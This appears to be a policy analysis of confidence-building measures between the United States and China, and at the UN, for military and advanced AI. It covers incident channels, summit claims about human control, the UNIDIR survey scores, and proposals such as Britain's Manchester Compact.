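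The announcement named no officials to send or receive warnings. Earlier lines between the two countries have failed because officials could not reach each other. In 1999, according to The Straits Times, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two governments to agree on points of contact, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents, so that they can establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

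The announcement also didn't require companies to report incidents to their own governments, which Triolo considers a precondition for the channel. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. A company that has lost control of an agent may prefer to keep quiet while it tries to fix the problem, which would leave its government unable to warn the other country.

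These gaps compound. For a warning to arrive in time, the company must notice the incident and tell its government, officials must decide that the incident qualifies, and someone on the other side must answer. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the warning arrives about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). A law that raised the chance of the company telling its government to 95 per cent would increase the total only to about 49 per cent. At these odds, a state that received no warning could infer little about whether an intrusion was deliberate.

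By early December the two governments had settled almost none of this in public. Bessent said in November that the channel was for alerting each other to "serious incidents", which leaves unclear what would qualify. VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was operational. Officials may have made more progress in private, and they would have good reason not to publish a list of contacts. But they could disclose whether there is a threshold, and whether companies must report, without publishing that list.

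### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account so far of what the two countries have in common. Speaking in New York, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange testing methods and share ways of keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

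The speech mentions several things to build confidence about without separating them. Exchanging test methods concerns the reliability of AI systems, while human judgment concerns control over them. Preventing a misunderstanding probably concerns intentions, if by "two systems" Bessent meant the two governments. If he meant AI systems that might react to each other, as rival trading programs do, talks about intentions would help little, and engineers would need to attend.

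Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report says the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for their relationship, but it presents the remarks on AI as Xi's own view. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* interprets the Chinese account more generously, as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI.

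The Americans announced more. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The same day Trump, who had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But he still rejected global rules for AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A deal between the two leading AI powers is compatible with that position, since it would give other countries no say.

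The table compares the main claims. Neither government has said what it thinks the confidence should be about, so the second column is an interpretation.

| Interest claimed as common | Object of confidence | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on nuclear use (2024) | Human control | Summary of the meeting | Summary of the meeting |
| Warnings of AI incidents (September 2026) | Intentions and reliability | Fact sheet | Foreign ministry statement |
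| No misunderstanding between the two systems (November 2026) | Intentions | Bessent's speech | Not in Xinhua's summit report |
| AI in general under human control (November 2026) | Human control | Bessent's speech | Xi, in Xinhua's summit report |
| A person involved in major military operations (November 2026) | Human control | Bessent on television | Not in Xinhua's summit report |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Unclear | Trump at a press conference | Not in Xinhua's summit report |

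The nuclear statement and the promise of a channel are the only points both governments have put in writing. Each was easier to accept than a general rule about AI, because the statement concerns one decision and the channel is a means of communication. American officials later made broader claims orally.

### What did the presidents agree about military decisions?

Bessent's statements leave it unclear whether the military agreement covers all military decisions or only major actions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then said in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later spoke of not launching a major military operation without human involvement.

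These are three different rules. Suppose a commander approves an air campaign on Monday, and software then chooses and attacks targets until Sunday without further human approval. The campaign breaks the first rule, because a machine made many military decisions alone. It may break the second, depending on whether each attack counts as a major action. It satisfies the third, because a person was involved in the launch. The third rule is compatible with the Pentagon's expectation that AI will one day initiate actions while humans monitor them.

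Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, argues in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without defined limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also wants researchers to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error could start or prolong a war.

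VOA adds that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Beijing may have stayed silent because it thinks Xi's general remark about human control already covers military decisions. Or it may be unwilling to publicly limit its armed forces, which Liao notes have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. Bessent may also have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. He was at the meeting, so his account deserves some weight. But a Chinese commander who has read only the Chinese report has no reason to think a new rule exists, and an American commander would be unwise to assume that the Chinese will follow one.

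At a separate meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Trump had pressed Xi in September for arms control negotiations between the three countries, according to the White House text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China can share the aim of avoiding nuclear war and still refuse to discuss numbers of weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, calls three-way arms control negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller.

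### Where things stood in early December

Neither government seems to have published the outcome of a formal session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue, although the White House had promised one by November. More is known about contacts between the two militaries. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and another working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The memorandum that Beijing announced in September was still unfinished in November, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

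These military talks may matter for AI even if nobody mentions AI in them. If an American autonomous vessel came too close to a Chinese destroyer, the two navies would probably treat it as an unsafe encounter, to be handled by the officers who already deal with those. The new channel would be more useful if an AI agent got loose on a civilian network, because no navy is responsible for such networks. The governments would have to decide which channel to use for a case in between, such as an agent that had broken into a port's control system.

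On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not seeking to strangle it, but he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The day before, three American government bodies had warned companies that doing business in China was becoming riskier, and the Chinese government accused them of smearing China. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami later in December.

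### Why talk to a rival you are trying to beat?

Sceptics doubt that the two countries can cooperate much on AI while each is trying to lead it. Bessent, who runs the American side of the dialogue, said in June that the biggest risk for America in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Some Americans who want to slow AI down also worry about a Chinese lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a safety slowdown in September and wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He thinks the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

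The accusations of copying add to the distrust. Before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September US agencies went further, saying the Chinese government was probably aware of such campaigns, which Beijing denies. An American official who believes this will suspect that any Chinese question about a model is an attempt to copy it.

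China has the opposite worry, that Washington will use AI safety to keep it behind. It says it takes safety seriously, but it has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Its suspicion is understandable, since a new American rule further restricting its access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade quoted in Global Times, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent has said the same in more diplomatic terms. It is unclear whether China gains enough from managing the risks to accept that advantage.

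Another objection is that Beijing benefits from talks that produce no results. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says that three summits have achieved Xi's goal, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If so, China's willingness to meet is weak evidence of its interest in AI safety. But the American chip rule took effect during the talks, so the meetings have not spared China every restriction.

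Most of these objections concern who will lead in AI, which an incident channel would barely affect. The channel would serve each country's own interests. A government that promptly warns its rival about its own runaway agent lowers the risk of retaliation, and the rival can protect its hospitals or power stations sooner. Sun argues that the mechanism does not depend on trust because it only requires both sides to admit they share vulnerabilities. McGuire, despite his doubts, thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

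*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking by the time an AI crisis arrives. The November meetings modestly support this, because they went ahead during a dispute over chips. Nobody knows whether such meetings would continue after something worse, such as one country's AI agent killing people in the other.

The sceptics have a stronger case about broader cooperation. Exchanging tests for dangerous capabilities, or agreeing on guardrails that limit what companies can build, would directly affect the race, and each government would ask who gained more. Even the incident channel is not wholly separate from the race. Triolo thinks it could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An American company that accuses Chinese rivals of copying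 its models will not want Washington to tell them how one of those models works. The two governments could reduce this problem by limiting a warning to what the other side needs in the first hours, such as which systems the agent has entered and when, and how to shut it out.

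## What do other states want the measures to achieve?

Only the United States and China would use the incident channel they announced in September 2026. Many other states buy AI-enabled weapons or have neighbours that do, and most of them argue for their positions at the United Nations. States there have disagreed more about how confidence-building measures relate to binding law than about what the measures should build confidence about.

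### The dispute in the autonomous weapons talks

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. A group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons there since 2016. Governments that disagree about whether to ban these weapons have all supported CBMs, but Puscas observes that what each government says about CBMs matches what it wants from the talks as a whole.

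The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, warned in a 2022 paper that CBMs should not substitute for a legally binding agreement. Ten states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, made the same point that year in a plan for a new protocol to the convention. Pakistan argued in 2023 that CBMs make sense only as a complement to binding rules. On this view, CBMs should make states more confident that others are obeying the law. If no law restricts when a drone may attack on its own, a government can still usefully explain to its neighbours how its drones choose targets, but they have no legal limit to hold it to.

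Russia's 2022 paper refers to CBMs only as part of regional and global security, without tying them to a treaty. Türkiye said in 2023 that states should proceed step by step and give priority to CBMs, to create better conditions for progress. Puscas groups the two positions together, but Türkiye's leaves room for a treaty later, whereas Russia has since opposed binding measures outright.

The United Kingdom said in 2023 that a treaty "cannot adequately fulfil the requirement for risk mitigation and confidence building measures". It did not rule out a treaty, but said that states would still need CBMs to put one into practice. This is a good argument where accidents are concerned. A ban on attacks without human approval would not stop a navigation fault from sending a drone across a border, or help the neighbouring state find out that it was a fault. But CBMs can't replace a treaty either,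 because a measure such as a hotline doesn't oblige any state to give up a weapon.

A government that opposes a treaty might support CBMs because it thinks they are useful, or because talks about them delay the treaty. Other states can't easily tell which reason it has, so supporters of a treaty have reason to be wary even of measures they think would help.

### What diplomats told UNIDIR

At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR held a closed workshop with diplomats from all the UN's regional groups. The diplomats discussed UNIDIR's list of possible CBMs for AI and scored each one for acceptability and impact, from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Acceptability meant how politically acceptable and feasible a measure was, and impact meant how much good they expected it to do. The table gives the average scores for ten of the measures.

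| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold Track II exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Spread knowledge of AI risks to other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold military dialogues on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Train experts to review whether weapons are lawful | 3.3 | 3.4 |
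| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state conducts its own legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Agree on a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The most acceptable measure, a national strategy, requires little of a government, which can write it on its own terms. Principles for high-risk uses had the highest impact score but were less acceptable, probably because states would have to sign a joint declaration. The diplomats seem to have recognised that the measures their governments would most readily accept would not help the most.

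Military dialogues nearly close this gap. They deal with dangerous situations, but a government can take part without promising anything. A measure achieves little if states reject it or if it has no effect, so it makes sense to judge each one by the lower of its two scores. Military dialogues and spreading knowledge about AI risks then rank highest, with 3.4 each.

The UN expert group did badly on both scores. Puscas thinks some states feared it would duplicate existing work, and that small delegations could not staff another set of meetings. One view at the workshop was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". The same diplomats rated informal exchanges on AI safety higher, so their doubts were mostly about the new institution.

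The dispute over a treaty can hold back a CBM. Puscas suggests that some states thought a code of conduct would be beneficial but feared that promoting one would undermine their demand for binding law.

These scores are weak evidence of what the world's governments want. Puscas calls them illustrative and says a larger group might have answered differently. Most of the differences are small, and an average can hide the objections that matter most. If 20 states gave a measure a 4 and the three strongest military powers gave it a 1, it would still average 3.6.

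The survey also asked how much good each measure would do without specifying what kind of good. One diplomat might have scored a national strategy highly because it would reassure neighbouring countries, and another because it would help their own ministries buy safer software. The scores therefore don't show what exactly the measures should build confidence in, a question Puscas raises in the same report. The closest the workshop came to an answer was a remark that all countries share an interest in "some certainty" about the technology and its use, which is confidence in AI itself more than in any particular rival.

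### Why states without advanced AI want training

Several workshop participants wanted CBMs to help "close the gaps" between countries that lead in AI and countries that don't. In arms control, capacity-building means giving other states training, equipment or money so that they can take part. Measures for outer space and cyber security already include it, but some participants thought AI would require more.

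Part of the reason is that officials need training to explain incidents involving AI. Suppose a small country buys surveillance drones from abroad and one strays over the border. If nobody in its defence ministry understands the software, the official who answers the hotline can't say what went wrong. Training that official would help the neighbour as much as the small country. Participants also expected that some CBMs might eventually become binding rules, which unprepared states would find harder to follow.

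Another reason is fairness. Some participants worried that talks about CBMs would exaggerate the dangers of AI and neglect its benefits, including for economic development. A government with little AI to declare gains little from exchanging declarations, so training can be its reward for joining, like the transfer that made an unequal agreement acceptable in the earlier example.

The leading states have their own reason to help. One argument at the workshop for worldwide measures was that malicious actors could otherwise "move to other countries that do not have constraints". But training an army to test its drones could also make the drones more effective, as common testing standards could. Training lawyers to review weapons carries less of this risk. The diplomats scored this training above publishing their own reviews on both scales, which may mean they would rather help each other than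 disclose more.

### UN votes and summits since 2024

In 2024 South Korea and the Netherlands proposed the first General Assembly resolution on military AI, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In the First Committee, which handles disarmament, 165 states voted for it and only Russia and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. When the two sponsors proposed another resolution in 2025, the vote was 166 to 5, with the United States now among the opponents, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

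A separate resolution in December 2025 demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States were among those that voted against it, according to a United Nations record. A vote against the resolution can be consistent with the 2024 agreement, in which the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution went further, covering whole systems of command and communication and referring to the future elimination of nuclear weapons. A government could object to either of those points and still intend to keep a person in charge of every launch.

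The 2025 resolution on military AI also led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of its kind. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that ideas ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", and the United States did not attend. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the United States told the First Committee in October that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", while the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control. The UN still adopted the Korean-Dutch resolution for a third year (Korea.net, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*).

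South Korea and the Netherlands have also led a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). Romansky's *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 57 states backed the first summit's call to action in 2023 and more than 60 backed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024. The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and the next is due in Nairobi in April 2027. The United States launched its own declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and 58 states had joined it by the end of that year. These documents contain broad principles, and states that attend the summits do not always endorse them.

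Romansky lists eight such initiatives up to 2024 and warns that they could duplicate each other or let states choose whichever forum suits them. Several African and Asian states had not taken part in any of them. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) write that the June talks could grow into a single UN forum, but they expect the number of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to make this difficult.

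The autonomous weapons talks reached a decision in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of the year, and in October 163 states had called for negotiations on one. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines, which would have taken five years to draft under its plan, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia held up the opening session by demanding that observers speak last. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains that one state can block an agreement because the convention's members decide by consensus.

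The members gave the expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the conference committed states to write something, which they had avoided for more than a decade, but postponed the dispute between Pakistan and Russia.

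### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an agreement that would cover more than weapons. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails".

| Guardrail | What it would make people confident about |
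|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Reliability and human control |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Capabilities and reliability |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | Whether the developers' claims are true |
| AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it | Who uses AI, and what for |

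The compact is clearer about its aims than most proposals for CBMs, but much of the confidence it built would be in companies. Governments and the public would learn more about what developers are doing, and a government might learn something about a rival's AI industry. None of the four guardrails deals with a rival's military plans. Britain also offers other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, which could meet some of the demand for training.

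The institute's own advice complicates the first guardrail. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. If so, no government can honestly assure others that the most advanced AI will stay under control. Independent checks could reduce everyone's confidence by giving them better information.

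American support is doubtful. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), although he has since spoken of "joint guardrails" with China. The timetable is also slow, since Burnham wants leaders to agree on the compact at their summit in November 2027. He acknowledged that the world could not wait to act until then, so the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Most developing countries, including Pakistan, are not members of the G20, so the compact could also revive the complaint that a few rich states write the rules.

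### European and Indian proposals

Romansky, an analyst at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, wants governments to draw on the European Union's AI Act of 2024 in their talks on military AI. The Act doesn't cover military AI, but it sorts civilian uses by risk. Governments could do the same for military uses, banning some and allowing others under conditions. This would at least shift the talks from definitions to particular dangers. Domain-specific principles received a high impact score in UNIDIR's survey, which suggests that diplomats find this approach appealing.

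The analogy is limited because EU members sorted the risks through shared institutions that can make binding law, which rival armies lack. Each army would probably also want its own weapons in the permitted group. Romansky acknowledges that the military uses most in need of oversight are also the ones that matter most to states' strategies, but replies that EU members agreed despite differences in their armed forces and security concerns. However, EU members are mostly allies, so their agreement is little evidence of what Russia and the United States could agree on.

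Romansky also proposes an international oversight body. It could eventually help with outside audits and methods for testing models, although it probably could not punish anyone. In the short term, Romansky expects a more modest body to gather expertise, perhaps with UNIDIR's help. UNIDIR has since moved in this direction by setting up a centre on AI, peace and security in summer 2026 and announcing a forum on military AI in October. Its director, Robin Geiss, said the centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Even the United States, which calls the UN the wrong forum, was willing to pay for research there. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, so the funding shows only that the powers do not object to it.

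Romansky goes too far in suggesting that the existence of these initiatives is itself a kind of CBM. Meetings can signal concern, but a government learns little about a rival's drones from knowing that both sent delegates to Seoul. Calling such meetings CBMs is the relabelling that Desjardins complained about in 1996.

India's proposals focus on nuclear weapons. In October 2026 its delegate, Manish Tewari, told the First Committee that humans should make any decision to use them. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India also said it was ready to turn its policy of not using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal commitment. It wants disarmament to proceed step by step, within a framework that applies equally to every country.

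India's pledge to keep humans in charge of launches would reassure other states about control, while its no-first-use pledge is a promise about intentions. A legal text would make no first use more embarrassing to abandon, but other states still couldn't verify the promise in advance. India's approach also leaves out most of the AI that armies already use. *Confidence-Building Measures for Responsible AI in the Military*, a paper from the United Service Institution of India, takes a broader approach, proposing measures on both capabilities and behaviour to reduce the risk of escalation. The measures on behaviour would be easier to check.

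### Should the measures lead to binding limits?

Supporters of a treaty hope that CBMs will be a first stage, because states that have agreed on terms, met regularly and reported incidents should find it easier to negotiate limits. The European rules on troop movements did grow stricter over time, though a change of leadership in Moscow helped. Other measures have not progressed. Nobody checks the biological weapons declarations still. The experts on autonomous weapons agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019, and seven years later governments are still arguing about whether to make any rules binding.

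The argument for modest CBMs is that they only work if rivals adopt them, and some rivals will refuse anything they see as the start of a treaty. Suppose a measure is worth 1 to every state, and that one state values a treaty at 10 while another would lose 10 from it. The first will reject the measure if it thinks the measure would lower the chance of a treaty by more than 10 percentage points, because it would then expect to lose more than it gained. The second will reject it if it thinks the chance would rise by more than 10 points. If they agree about the likely effect, both will accept the measure only if it changes the chance by 10 points or less. If the measure were worth 3 to each of them, that limit would be 30 points, so both can accept a very useful measure even if they disagree a good deal about how it will affect the chance of a treaty.

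The two states may also accept the same measure because they expect different things from it. This probably partly explains the November mandate. A supporter of binding rules can hope the experts will recommend them, while an opponent can expect to block them in 2028.

Critics worry that modest confidence-building measures (CBMs) will delay a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners want limits before these weapons become too common to regulate, and a government under pressure to act can cite a new hotline or code of conduct as evidence that it is doing something. This is a real risk, but CBMs are not the main obstacle to a treaty. Russia and the United States resisted binding rules in November for military reasons, and they would probably have done so even if nobody had proposed a CBM.

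States that want a treaty could also negotiate one without the major military powers. Romansky points to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa pushed through despite resistance from those powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might build a norm against them, but its members would still need a way to find out whether a Russian or American drone had crossed their border on purpose. With or without a treaty, a list of contacts and an agreed definition of an incident would help with that, and governments could adopt both without first saying whether they want a treaty.
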